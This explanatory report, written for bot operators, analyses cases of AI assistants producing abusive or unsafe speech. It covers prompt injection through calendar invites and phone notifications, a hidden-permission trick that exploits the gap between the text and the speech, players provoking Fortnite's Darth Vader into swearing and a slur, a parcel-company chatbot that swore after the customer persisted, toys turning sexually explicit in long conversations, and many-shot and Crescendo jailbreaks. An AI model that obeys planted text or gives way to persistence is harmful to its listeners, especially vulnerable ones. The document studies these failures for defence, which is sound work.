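The impact score is the highest of four ratings, for financial, operational, safety and privacy harm. Nassi and colleagues rated the abuse "negligible" on every count except safety, where they rated it "moderate". A matrix then combines impact and likelihood into an overall risk. These are the relevant entries, with the researchers' examples of each level of safety impact.

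| Safety impact | Example | Risk if "very likely" | Risk if "unlikely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | The user hears disinformation | Medium | Very low |
| Moderate | The user hears offensive material, or someone turns on the boiler | High | Low |
| Severe | Someone opens a window that a burglar could use | Very high | Medium |
| Critical | Someone hijacks the user's car on the road | Critical | Medium |

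The abuse therefore gets a "High" rating, as do three other attacks, while six rank higher. (The researchers say that 73 percent of the threats rated "High" or worse, but ten out of 14 is 71 percent.) The rating for abuse doesn't depend on a precise estimate of likelihood, because with a "moderate" impact, the matrix gives "High" as long as the six factors add up to at least 11 out of 18.

### Whether "moderate" is fair

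The impact rating is easier to dispute, because it puts telling someone to commit suicide on the same level as switching on their boiler. The descriptions of the two levels above "moderate" mention only physical effects, so psychological harm can't be rated higher than "moderate", however severe it is.

One argument for "moderate" is that the scale has to describe a typical user, and most people would probably be shaken but recognise that something had gone wrong with the assistant. Danni Morritt, whose Echo speaker told her to stab herself, called her husband over to listen. Nobody has measured how people react to such a message, and doing so ethically would be hard.

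But the attacker in this study chooses the victim and the outcome in advance, which is why Nassi and colleagues call these attacks "targeted". Their examples of possible attackers include a spouse, a boss and a former friend. Such a person may know that the victim is depressed or waiting for test results. The false diagnosis would then sound plausible, and the call to suicide would reach someone at real risk of acting on it.

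The researchers rate opening a window as "severe" because of what might follow, even though the act itself harms nobody. By the same reasoning, a call to suicide aimed at a vulnerable person should be at least "severe", which would raise the risk from "High" to "Very high". A company whose phone line serves patients, bereaved customers or people in debt should probably use the higher rating, since many of its callers will be vulnerable and the bot usually cannot identify them.

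### The risk after the proposed defences

The researchers estimated that an attacker facing their proposed defences would need advanced AI skills, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the safeguards and several months. Those assumptions give the average of 1.17 in the table, which counts as "unlikely" and lowers the risk of abusive speech from "High" to "Low".

A small change in scoring would change this result. The cut-off for "unlikely" is 1.2, so one more point on any factor would move the attack up a level and make the risk "Medium". A "severe" impact would also make the risk "Medium", even without that point.

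It is also doubtful how well the defences would work against harmful speech. One of the two that the researchers name for this purpose checks the assistant's output against a fixed list of offensive words. This would probably have stopped the message they demonstrated, but it would miss a false diagnosis in polite language.

The other runs the request twice, with and without the outside data, and treats a difference in outcome as a warning sign. This makes more sense for actions than for speech. Reading a calendar should never open a window, but a reply about next week's meetings will always be different if the software leaves out the calendar, so someone would still have to decide which differences were suspicious.

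### What Google changed

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on February 22, 2025, through its reward programme for people who find security flaws. Google asked for 90 days to develop fixes and met the researchers on March 6. It published a description of its defences on June 13 and gave the researchers a statement for the paper on June 26. They presented the work in August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. According to Witts, Google paid them a bounty.

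In its statement, Google said the researchers' report had led it to speed up work on its defences, which it had deployed before the findings became public. It said it had rerun the original attacks, along with many variations, to confirm that the fixes worked, but gave no success rates. It also called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on its live products.

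Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes five layers of protection, on top of training Gemini 2.5 with examples of attacks:

- Classifiers, which are separate models, look for malicious instructions in material such as emails and files and remove them before Gemini answers.
- Extra instructions around the content remind Gemini to do what the user asked and ignore any commands in the material.
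- A filter removes suspicious links and blocks images from outside addresses.
- Gemini asks the user to confirm risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event.
- A notice tells the user when Google has blocked an attack.

These layers offer less protection against abuse than against theft or unwanted actions. Abusive speech needs no link, so filtering links doesn't stop it, and asking users to confirm an insult before they hear it makes no sense. The notice helps only after another layer has worked. Protection against abuse therefore depends on the classifiers, the reminders and the model's own training. The reminders resemble the instructions to be sceptical that operators can add to guard against planted documents, and there is conflicting evidence on whether those instructions work.

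Google may also have some protection at the output stage. Andy Wen, a senior director of security product management at the company, told Wired that its models check for signs of prompt injection when the prompt arrives, while the model works out its answer, and in the finished answer. Wen did not say whether the last check would catch a cruel sentence that showed no other sign of an attack.

The fixes did not prevent all later attacks through calendar invitations. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes an attack by the firm Miggo Security, which hid instructions in an invitation's description. When the user asked about the day's schedule, Gemini copied a summary of private meetings into a new event, which the attacker could read in many company calendars. The user received a harmless reply. Google has since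 fixed this flaw too. The attack stole data and involved no abusive speech, but it used the same kind of invitation and question as the earlier one.

Google no longer talks about a permanent fix. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". The company now keeps a catalogue of known attacks, generates variations on them and retrains its classifiers on the results. Simple rules can quickly block a new attack during the slower retraining. Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often, but does not give the rates.

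### Who could send the invitation, and whether anyone has

The researchers carried out every attack on their own accounts, so no member of the public heard the abuse. Wen told Wired that malicious hackers had not exploited the flaws and that real prompt injection attacks were "exceedingly rare".

Wen also objected that the researchers had changed a default setting that controls who can add events to a calendar. They replied that they had demonstrated some of the 14 attacks through email subjects or document titles, which do not depend on that setting. It isn't clear whether the abusive message was one of these, because a summary table in their paper lists a Google document as its route, while the detailed description gives a calendar title.

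A Google Calendar setting affects whether a stranger's invitation is added automatically. The calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds. Calendly's *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, updated in September 2026, says that Google Calendar now adds events automatically by default only if the user has interacted with the sender before. An IT guide from Brown University calls this a new default and warns that reversing it would let scammers put events straight into a calendar.

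This setting should stop many strangers. It does little against a former partner or an angry colleague, who will usually count as a known sender and is more likely than a stranger to want to hurt the calendar's owner. A company's phone line may have no such setting, since a parcel company, for example, has to accept delivery notes from people it has never dealt with.

Google has also looked for hidden instructions on the public web. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive that collects two to three billion pages a month, for phrases typical of such instructions. They sorted the results with Gemini and checked a final selection by hand. Many of the genuine cases were pranks or attempts to promote a business, and one invisible passage told AI systems to change their conversational tone. Malicious cases rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but most were crude.

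Of the results in that search, the tone prank is the closest to an attempt at abusive speech, and Google classed it as mostly harmless. The search could not have found an attack like the one on Google Assistant, because calendars and inboxes are not part of the public web. To learn about attacks there, outsiders mostly have to rely on what Google says it has seen.

### Phone notifications and words the listener never hears

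Or Yair, one of the three researchers and a team leader at the security firm SafeBreach, later tested the new defences. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes a similar attack through phone notifications. Gemini's voice assistant on Android can read out incoming messages, so anyone able to send the user a text, WhatsApp or Slack message could put instructions into its context. Yair could again make the assistant produce toxic content, less than two months after Google had said its fixes worked.

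SafeBreach reported the problem to Google on August 17, 2025, and Google confirmed on November 14 that improvements to its classifiers had fixed it. The details became public on June 3, 2026. According to TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*, the researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

The speed of this work counts against the "Low" rating in the earlier paper. Google's defences were not identical to those the researchers had proposed, so this was not a direct test. But Yair used trial and error, without inside knowledge, to work out how one of Google's new checks behaved, and the account mentions no cluster of processors. If only the equipment score went back from 1 to 3, the average would be 1.5 and the risk of abusive speech would be "Medium".

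Notifications, unlike calendar titles, also let an attacker impersonate the user's contacts. In a demonstration, Yair made the assistant announce a fake work request as if it came from one of the user's real contacts, whose name the attacker did not need to know in advance. An attacker could presumably attribute abuse to a relative or a manager in the same way, and a driver who was only listening could not easily check.

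The most useful finding for voice bots is that an attacker can exploit the difference between what the assistant produces and what the user hears. Google had added a check to stop planted text from triggering an action later in the conversation. As far as Yair could tell, the check compared the assistant's last output with the user's answer to see whether a "yes" made sense as permission. Yair made the assistant include a request for permission that the user could not understand or that the speech software did not read aloud, and then ask an innocent question that the user did hear. When the user said "yes" to the innocent question, the system treated the answer as permission for the action.

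Voice assistants make this easier because they often turn the microphone on after asking a question, which encourages the user to answer. Here an attacker deliberately made the spoken reply differ from the written one, whereas the two differed by accident in the speech models that Kim and colleagues tested.

The same gap could hide the cause of abusive speech. A sentence that the software never reads aloud still becomes part of the context and can influence later replies. If a bot insults a caller three turns after such a sentence, a supervisor who listens to the recording will hear an insult with no apparent cause. Someone who reads only the transcript may assume that the caller heard everything in it. The operator needs to keep both the recording and the transcript, along with any messages or records that the bot read during the call.

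It could also remove unspoken text from the conversation history before the next turn, but that would leave in sentences that the bot speaks in a language the caller doesn't know.

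## Players make Fortnite's Darth Vader swear

In May 2025, players of the online game Fortnite deliberately got Darth Vader to swear, whereas the user who received abuse in the experiments on Google's assistants had only asked an ordinary question. The episode still matters to companies with phone lines because it shows how a forbidden word can pass from a caller's speech into the bot's.

### The morning of May 16

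Epic Games' *This Will Be a Day Long Remembered* (2025) introduced a Darth Vader who could converse with Fortnite players. Once a player had recruited him, the whole team could take turns talking to him by pressing a button. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated his replies, and a speech model from ElevenLabs read them in the voice of James Earl Jones, who voiced Vader in the films and died in 2024.

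PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025) gives a timeline. The character went live at 7 am Eastern time. By 8:30, people were sharing a clip in which the streamer Loserfruit swore at Vader while asking about food. Vader repeated the f-word and told her that such vulgarity did not suit her. About 40 minutes later, another clip appeared in which Vader seemed to use a homophobic slur. At 11:19, Epic announced that it had already released a hotfix, a small change to a live product, and that the swearing shouldn't happen again.

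Epic also said it released this fix within 30 minutes of the swearing, according to GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* (2025). If so, the fix was in place by about 9 am, more than two hours before the announcement and shortly before the slur clip appeared. Kotaku also reports that players found other ways to wear down the character's defences and obtain slurs after Epic had patched out the expletives.

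### What Epic confirmed

Epic's response leaves little doubt that the swearing clip was real, but the slur is less certain. GamesRadar+ could not tell what the players had said to Vader or whether someone had edited the recording. PC Gamer inferred from Vader's reply that the players had asked for British slang for cigarettes, which includes a word that is also an anti-gay slur.

PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) reproduces Epic's answer, which said that Vader had been replying to a prompt about "carcinogens" and that a hotfix should prevent such a response. This comes close to confirming that the clip is real, because Epic is unlikely to have fixed a reply that never happened. But Epic did not name the word or publish the conversation.

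The other reports are based on players' clips. PinkNews reported that these include racist slurs, and Kotaku collected a long list of strange remarks. Vader told one player that their performance suggested they were adopted, and warned another of "consequences far beyond this game". It is hard to know what led to these lines without the full conversations. Some are also roughly what a film villain is supposed to say, so they are weak evidence that a safeguard failed.

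### How the word got through

Vader used the chain design. Disney, which owns Star Wars, said that Epic processed the player's audio to generate a reply and kept neither the audio nor the transcriptions. Players could also type to the character. VideoGamer's *You can now talk to Darth Vader in Fortnite* reports that Vader could comment on the team's names, weapons and outfits, so players could probably also add text to the context through their chosen names.

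When Loserfruit swore, her words became part of the text from which Gemini predicted its reply. Scoldings often quote the offending word, so repeating it was a natural continuation. Vader was objecting to her language, although Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* describes this as cursing back. In the slur clip, Vader was answering a question about vocabulary, if PC Gamer reported the question correctly. Neither player had to give the model new instructions.

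Epic had three layers of protection against such replies: Gemini's safety settings, system instructions and filters. Developers can adjust Gemini's safety settings, but Epic did not say how it had set them. Epic told Game File that its team had built the instructions and filters to prevent replies that broke its rules or could harm players.

The published wording of the instructions comes from people who searched the game's files, not from Epic. In the version that VideoGamer published, Vader had to refer players who expressed sadness or anxiety to professional help, avoid real-life politics and religion, resist prompt injection, and never "say or repeat any offensive word". If the list is genuine, Epic had anticipated almost exactly what Loserfruit did.

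An instruction like this makes the model less likely to produce the word, but the model still can, so the last layer has to catch whatever gets past the instructions. The word in the clip was the "-ing" form of the expletive, so a filter that looked only for the basic form would have missed it.

### Why a word list can miss what people hear

The simplest output filter compares the spelling of each word in a reply with a list of forbidden words, even though the person on the line only hears the reply. The table compares three ways an operator could enforce a ban on the word "duck": matching whole words, looking for the four letters anywhere, and looking for the sound anywhere, including across the gap between two words.

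| Text of the reply | Should the filter block it? | Whole words | Letters anywhere | Sound anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| duck | Yes | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| ducking | Yes | Misses | Blocks | Blocks |
| duk | Yes, if the voice says "duck" | Misses | Misses | Blocks |
| duckling | No | Allows | Blocks wrongly | Blocks wrongly |
| your old Uckfield address | No | Allows | Allows | Blocks wrongly |

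A caller can hear a forbidden word even when it is misspelled, because speech synthesis software has to pronounce whatever text it receives, including unfamiliar words. It may well say "duk" exactly as it says "duck", so a caller wouldn't notice the odd spelling as a reader would.

Some phrases can get past a word filter without being misspelled. PC Gamer saw signs that an old prank would work on Vader, in which the victim reads out a name that looks ordinary but sounds obscene. If a player says such a name, a speech recogniser may transcribe it in its ordinary spelling. The name then doesn't match anything on a list of banned words, and the synthesiser says it aloud.

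Epic has not published enough to show whether an altered spelling got past its filters on May 16. Checking this would require the text that Gemini produced, the result of each check and the finished audio, but the clips contain only the audio. Loserfruit had said the word plainly, so a gap in the list could explain her case just as well.

An operator can reduce the problem by converting each reply to phonetic symbols and comparing those with the sounds of forbidden words. As the table suggests, this can also cause false alarms on harmless words such as "Uckfield", a town in southern England that a parcel company's bot must be able to name. The operator could also transcribe the finished audio and check the transcript, but that takes time, and the speech recogniser may produce the harmless spelling again.

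### What a fix for one word leaves open

Adding the missing form of one expletive to a blocklist takes minutes and reliably stops that form, but not other spellings or other words. A word with both an innocent and an abusive meaning is harder to handle, because the list has to forbid both uses or neither. Epic did not say whether its hotfixes changed a list, the instructions or something else, so the second hotfix may have been broader than the first.

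A reply can also be hostile without containing a forbidden word. In Kotaku's collection, Vader calls Pride Month "a fleeting celebration of identity" and tells the player to "continue to cling to your delusions". A gay player could reasonably find that more hurtful than the f-word. No list of offensive words would stop it, but a trained filter might, because it judges the meaning of a whole sentence.

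### DPD's chatbot swore because a customer asked

The failure at the parcel company DPD in January 2024 was simpler. Futurism reports that DPD's text chatbot at first refused to swear for a customer, Ashley Beauchamp, but did so after two requests. Fortune (2024) quotes it as saying it would be as helpful as possible, "even if it means swearing".

DPD's bot obeyed a request to swear, whereas Vader repeated a word while objecting to it. A list of banned words would have been enough to stop DPD's bot, because it used the normal spelling and the customer read the reply on a screen. DPD's bot refused at first, which shows that it had some protection against swearing, but the customer got past it by persisting.

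According to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*, DPD said it had used AI in its chat successfully for years and blamed the swearing on an error after a system update. That may be true, since an update can remove an instruction or replace the model. But DPD did not explain the error, so other operators can't learn much from it. Epic kept Vader running and patched it, whereas DPD switched off the AI part of its chat.

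### How much harm a prank does

There is a good case for not taking these incidents very seriously. PC Gamer's writer considered a stray f-word "pretty harmless", and Loserfruit's team whooped with laughter when they heard it. Beauchamp seemed to enjoy himself too. Cyprus Mail's *UK parcel firm disables AI after poetic bot goes rogue* (2024) reports that he joked on television that DPD might now hold his parcel hostage, and that this would be "totally on me". An adult who asks a machine for a swear word and gets one has suffered no harm worth mentioning. An operator that counted such cases together with unprovoked abuse would misjudge its risks.

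A slur is different because it demeans people who may hear it without having prompted the bot. Vader belonged to a team whose members took turns talking to him, so a player could presumably hear a reply that a teammate had provoked. The listener might be a friend who knew about the prank or a stranger who was its target. Most customer phone lines have only one caller at a time, but other people may hear a call on speaker in a car or a kitchen.

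Fortnite is popular with children, and Disney said that players under 13, or under their country's digital age of consent if that is higher, needed a parent's permission to talk to Vader. This gave parents control over younger children's conversations with him but left out most teenagers. The published descriptions do not make clear whether a child without permission could still hear a teammate's conversation with Vader. Epic also penalized players who kept provoking him. Vader would eventually leave the squad, and the player could not recruit him again in that session. The rest of the squad might have heard several offensive replies before he left.

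The harm to the operator is easy to overstate. Beauchamp's post about DPD had 1.1 million views within days, and the company temporarily lost a working part of its customer service. Epic and Disney had to explain why a dead actor's voice was swearing in an all-ages game, after his family had approved its use for "fans of all ages". But Game File suggested that the flood of clips might also be effective marketing, and Peters called the character a huge hit in The Verge's *A lot more AI characters are coming to Fortnite*.

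Pranks matter for a phone line mainly because other callers can run into the same weakness. The Parloa poll found that some callers swear only to get past an automated agent. If the bot repeats the word while scolding one of them, an angry customer who wasn't trying to trick it hears swearing from the company.

A prank can also teach someone how to abuse another customer. Suppose the man with a grudge calls the parcel company about his own parcel and discovers a spelling that its filter misses and its synthesiser pronounces as an insult. He can then type that spelling into the delivery note for the woman he wants to harass, and the bot will say the insult to her though she did nothing to prompt it. Operators should therefore treat a viral clip as a test result and check every route by which the same text could reach another customer.

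### Epic's later talking characters

In June 2025, Saxs Persson, the Epic executive in charge of the Fortnite ecosystem, told Peters that Vader had been a "learning experience". He said the company had built several layers of safety checks and was ready to fix problems quickly. Epic also planned to let people who build their own games inside Fortnite, called islands, create talking characters with the same safety tools.

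Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) announced an experimental version in April. It ran on the newer Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and ElevenLabs software still turned the model's text into speech. Epic Games' *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026) then announced the feature's public release.

This made it possible for developers, as well as players, to cause the abuse. Epic had written Vader's instructions itself, so he generally became hostile only when a player provoked him. An island's developer now writes the character's personality and could, in principle, make it cruel to polite players. New rules forbid characters that get around Epic's safety systems, give medical or mental health guidance, or act as romantic partners. Developers who break these rules can be banned. Epic has also added its own safety layers, which matter more to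 the first player who meets a cruel character, because a ban comes only after that player has been harmed.

Epic Games' *Developing Personas Overview in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* describes further limits. Developers cannot edit the personalities of 17 well-known Fortnite characters, so they cannot rewrite one to be abusive. The model's session clears after each round, so hostility cannot carry over between rounds, though it can still build up in a long conversation within one. Epic does not currently support talking characters on brand islands. It gives no reason, but on Vader's first day a player standing near an officially licensed Jeep got him to dismiss it as having little purpose.

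None of these documents gives a failure rate, so readers cannot tell how much safer the newer characters are. According to Epic Games' *LLM Conversations in Unreal Editor for Fortnite*, a player's report now sends the company a text log of the conversation, which it uses to improve the safeguards. Epic still does not store the player's audio, so if a player reports an insult that depended on pronunciation, the reviewer may find only a harmless-looking name in the log.

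## A talking teddy bear whose safeguards weakened in long conversations

A talking toy may keep one conversation going for an hour, whereas Epic clears the session of Fortnite's newer talking characters after each round. In November 2025, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that a teddy bear called Kumma had become sexually explicit in long conversations with its testers. The testers only talked to the bear and did not plant a document or message for it to read.

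Kumma didn't insult anyone, so the case is evidence about safeguards in general rather than abuse. But a phone bot's rule against abusing callers depends on the same kind of instructions and training as a toy's rule against adult subjects, and a long conversation could weaken either rule.

### What PIRG tested

For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four toys but could fully test only three, because the fourth would not stay connected to the internet. Curio's Grok is a stuffed rocket for ages 3 to 12 and is unrelated to xAI's model of the same name. Miko 3 is a small wheeled robot for ages 5 to 10. Kumma, a $99 bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, came with no age range or age setting. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but owners could choose another model on a website.

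The testers set the user's age to 5 on the other two toys. They asked all three about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence. They raised the mature subjects early in some conversations, and also in longer conversations of ten minutes to an hour.

| Toy | Where to find dangerous objects | Mature subjects early on | Mature subjects in longer conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curio's Grok | Mostly refused, but mentioned plastic bags | Often changed the subject | Kept to its limits |
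| Miko 3 | Mostly refused, but mentioned plastic bags and matches | Usually referred the user to an adult | Forgot almost everything between prompts |
| Kumma | Mentioned knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Gave some information, then tried to change the subject | Discussed sex in detail |

When a tester asked where to find knives, Kumma suggested a kitchen drawer or a knife block and said it was important to ask an adult for help. After the testers switched it to the Mistral Large model, it explained in four numbered steps how to light a match, then warned against ever playing with matches alone. PIRG lists these answers separately from its tests of long conversations, so they are not evidence that longer conversations weaken the bear's safeguards.

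The sexual content is better evidence. In one conversation, the tester talked with Kumma about the cartoon Peppa Pig and innocent things to do on a date, then mentioned a sexual term. Kumma immediately explained the term and, a little later, asked which practice would be the most fun to explore. In other conversations, which lasted up to an hour, Kumma became more explicit and introduced sexual scenarios that the tester had not mentioned.

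FoloToy's chief executive, Wang Le, objected that the testers "used some words children would not use", according to an AFP report in Newsmax, *AI Toys Look for Bright Side After Troubled Start* (2026). PIRG had already conceded that a child was unlikely to use the term or ask the questions in the same way. This makes the test weaker evidence of what a typical five-year-old would hear, but the testers' wording doesn't explain why the bear kept introducing subjects they hadn't raised.

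Miko 3 sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the name of a shooting game for players aged 17 and over, and began talking about the game. In a voice product, the speech recogniser can add an unsuitable subject to the context even though nobody mentioned it.

### FoloToy's audit and the bear's return

PIRG published its findings on November 13. FoloToy suspended sales of all its products and announced a company-wide safety audit. OPB's *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) reports that OpenAI then suspended FoloToy's access to its models for violating its policies. Futurism's *Bear Market* quotes FoloToy as saying it had begun to restore sales after "a full week of rigorous review". By November 27, AFP had found the bear on sale again at the same price, according to Malay Mail's *Singapore‑based FoloToy’s ‘Kumma’ AI teddy bear back on sale* (2025).

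It is unclear which model Kumma used after that. FoloToy's website named a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. But *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reported that the page where owners choose a model listed two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and Wang told AFP that FoloToy had moved to a more advanced OpenAI model. OpenAI told PIRG for a March 2026 report that FoloToy's access was still revoked. Futurism's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* suggests that FoloToy could have opened a new account under another name, or that its claim to offer GPT-5.1 was untrue.

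Opening a new account would not have been hard. PIRG tried signing up as a developer with several AI companies, and only Anthropic asked what PIRG planned to build or whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated teddy-bear chatbot on three of the companies' platforms, each in under 15 minutes.

FoloToy says in *Building AI Toys for Families* that it tightened its rules on content and topics and now enforces them through an online control layer that owners cannot change. PIRG retested Kumma in December 2025 and found it "better behaved", a phrase FoloToy quotes. PIRG reported improvement again in November 2026, according to ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk*, so the fix seems to have lasted. But FoloToy changed its safeguards and apparently its model at about the same time, so outsiders cannot tell which change helped.

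### A rabbit and a panda

PIRG's November 2026 tests covered seven toys. KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* reports that two of them, the Alilo Smart AI Bunny and the GoLabs AI Panda, at first responded as if they were talking to a child, but later stopped doing so and discussed sex explicitly. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote both annual reports, said the bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes and the panda's after 30 to 40, and that it took extended questioning to get past them.

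Alilo, the rabbit's maker, had a year to fix the problem. In December 2025, Newsmax's *AI-Powered Toys for Kids Trigger Safety Warnings* (2025) reported that PIRG had held long sexual conversations with the same product. Alilo replied at the time that the toy had several layers of safeguards.

The panda also had a longer-term memory and could resume a conversation a month later. Switching it off and on did not restore its safeguards, so the context from an older sibling's conversation could carry over to a small child's.

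Most of the seven toys did not become sexually explicit, but CBS News' *Maryland group shares annual "Trouble in Toyland" list ahead of holiday shopping* reports that all seven, apparently including the improved Kumma, gave some information about where to find dangerous objects. A toy that is safe on one subject can therefore still give unsafe answers on another, whether the conversation is short or long.

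Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed their listings for the flagged products. Amazon then pulled children's AI toys from every brand it had not approved. On November 24, New York's governor signed a five-year statewide ban on selling AI toys for children, which takes effect after 90 days, according to WPXI's *Amazon pulls AI toys until proven safe* (2026).

### Whether length caused the failures

A long conversation can look more dangerous than a short one even if the safeguards never weaken, because it gives the bot more chances to fail. If each reply has the same independent probability q of being unsafe, the probability of at least one unsafe reply in n replies is

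P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

With q at 1 percent, this is about 10 percent for a conversation of 10 replies and 63 percent for one of 100.

Chance certainly plays some part in how these toys answer. In WSB-TV's *‘Would you like to learn how matches work?’*, a producer asked the Alilo rabbit where the matches were in the house, and it refused to help. On another occasion, a reporter asked a similar question and the rabbit suggested a kitchen drawer near the stove. Murray and colleagues also found that the toys they tested gave different answers to the same question, and they present the replies in their report as a sample.

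Two details suggest that the safeguards weakened. The rabbit and the panda at first treated the user as a child but later stopped, which looks like a lasting change rather than one unlucky reply. Kumma's lapses came in runs, each more explicit than the last, whereas independent failures would be scattered through the conversation.

However, in Kumma's most explicit conversation, the tester also raised several sexual subjects and pursued them more persistently. The same persistence in the first two minutes might have produced much the same result. Long conversations also do not always end badly. Curio's Grok readily talked about dying gloriously in battle in Norse mythology, but when a tester asked whether they would have weapons as a Norse warrior, it steered the game back to make-believe without real weapons.

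In an August 2025 statement quoted by PIRG, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade". PIRG sees the same pattern in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old American who died by suicide after long use of ChatGPT. His family is suing OpenAI.

### Why the bot's instructions might lose their hold

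The system prompt stays the same length while the conversation grows. Suppose a toy's system prompt takes up 500 tokens and each exchange with the child adds 100. The system prompt makes up 83 percent of the context after one exchange, 33 percent after ten and less than 5 percent after a hundred.

Model makers train their models to give the system prompt special weight, so it can have a large influence even when it is a small share of the text. But there is some direct evidence that this influence declines as a conversation grows. In a 2024 experiment, Kenneth Li and colleagues gave copies of a chat model each their own system prompt and had them talk to each other. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly from its assigned character within eight rounds. Li's team linked the drift to attention,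 the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it chooses the next one. Less of the model's attention went to the system prompt as the conversation grew, and a method that increased this attention reduced the drift.

That supports the explanation fairly well for one model, but the model dates from 2023. Also, a conversation between two copies of a chatbot is not much like a child talking to a teddy bear or a caller making a complaint.

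Kumma's earlier replies may matter more than how much of the context the system prompt takes up. Once the bear has answered one sexual question, its context contains an example for it to imitate.

Anthropic researchers measured the effect of such examples in 2024, on models that are now several generations old. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil and colleagues placed up to 256 invented exchanges, in which an assistant gave harmful answers, before a new harmful request. A handful of examples had little effect, but hundreds could overcome a model's safety training. The effect followed a power law, which in its simplest form is

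−ln p(n) = C × n^(−α)

Here p(n) is the probability of the harmful reply after n examples, and ln is the natural logarithm. A larger C makes the reply less likely to begin with, and a larger α makes its probability rise faster as examples are added. The table uses invented values, with α = 0.5, to show how the formula behaves.

| Examples in the context | Probability if C = 8 | Probability if C = 16 |
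|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 14% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% |

Doubling C makes the harmful reply about 3,000 times less likely after one example. With these values, using four times as many examples cancels that reduction. The researchers found that ordinary safety training mostly raised C and left α about the same, so it delayed the failure without preventing it. An operator who tests a bot only with single questions would see the large improvement in the first row but not how much smaller it is by the last.

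The power law fits Kumma's escalation better than its first explicit answer. Kumma explained the sexual term as soon as the tester used it, when it had no earlier explicit answers to imitate. An hour's conversation is also unlikely to contain close to 256 lapses. The experiment supports the idea that bad replies make more bad replies likely, but its numbers do not predict how long the safeguards on a toy or a phone bot will hold.

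Gradual requests may also weaken a bot's safeguards because each request goes only slightly beyond what the bot has already given, so there is no obvious point at which to refuse. Murray and colleagues write that safeguards often fail in longer conversations, especially when the user approaches a harmful subject gradually. They cite a 2024 study in which Microsoft researchers used this approach, which they called Crescendo, to get leading chatbots of the time to break their rules.

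That study supports the explanation for users who are trying to get past the safeguards, but it provides less evidence about people who are just talking. The explanation is also hard to separate from the effect of examples, because each small concession the bot makes stays in the context as an example. An experimenter could separate the two by deleting those concessions from the context before asking the next question.

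### Drifting away from the assistant

Another line of research looks at the character the model plays. Developers train a model to behave as a helpful, polite assistant, but the model has also learned from its training text to imitate many other kinds of speaker. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* summarises a 2025 essay in which the blogger Nostalgebraist argues that this assistant is a loosely defined fictional character, which the model fills in with whatever its training suggests. If so, a long conversation could lead the model to behave differently from the assistant the operator intended.

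Anthropic's *The Assistant Axis* (Lu and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure this from the inside. The researchers looked for a direction in a model's internal activity that separates its usual assistant from the other characters it can play. They could then score each reply by its projection on that direction:

score = (a · v) / ‖v‖

Here a is a vector describing the model's activity during the reply, and v is the vector pointing towards the assistant. A high score means the model is close to its usual character, and a score that falls over several turns means it is drifting.

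To find out what causes drift, Lu and colleagues took 15,000 user messages from long conversations with each model they studied. They turned each message into a vector with a small embedding model and used regression to relate the vectors to the score of the reply that followed. They then grouped similar messages to see which kinds led to the highest and lowest scores.

| Messages that kept the model in character | Messages that made it drift |
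|---|---|
| Requests for a limited, well-defined task | Pressing the model to reflect on its own workings |
| Technical explanations | Demanding that it describe its experiences |
| Requests to refine earlier work | Creative writing in which it has to take on a voice |
| How-to questions | Revealing emotional vulnerability |

So the kind of conversation matters as well as its length. A model may stay in character through an hour of small technical tasks, while a shorter conversation about feelings could move it further out of character. Most customer lines handle limited tasks, such as tracking a parcel or changing a delivery date, and a caller who asks for ten of these in a row probably won't make the bot drift. But an upset caller who starts talking about a bereavement is sending the kind of message that led to drift.

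Toys get many more of the risky messages, because children tell them their troubles and ask them to pretend. ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon pulls most children's AI toys and tightens rules for sellers* reports that all five toys tested by the child-safety group Common Sense Media failed. Most refused direct questions about sex or violence, but during pretend play some discussed sex in detail or acted out violent scenes. We would expect this from the Anthropic results, but the testers did not measure the toys' internal activity, and a simple filter that looks only for direct questions could fail in the same way. The written transcripts often left out words or whole sentences, so parents who relied on them could have missed part of what their child heard.

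A model can drift without doing harm, for example by leaving its usual character to play a friendly dragon. The score shows only that the model has moved away from the behaviour its developers trained most heavily, so an operator still has to check what it says after drifting.

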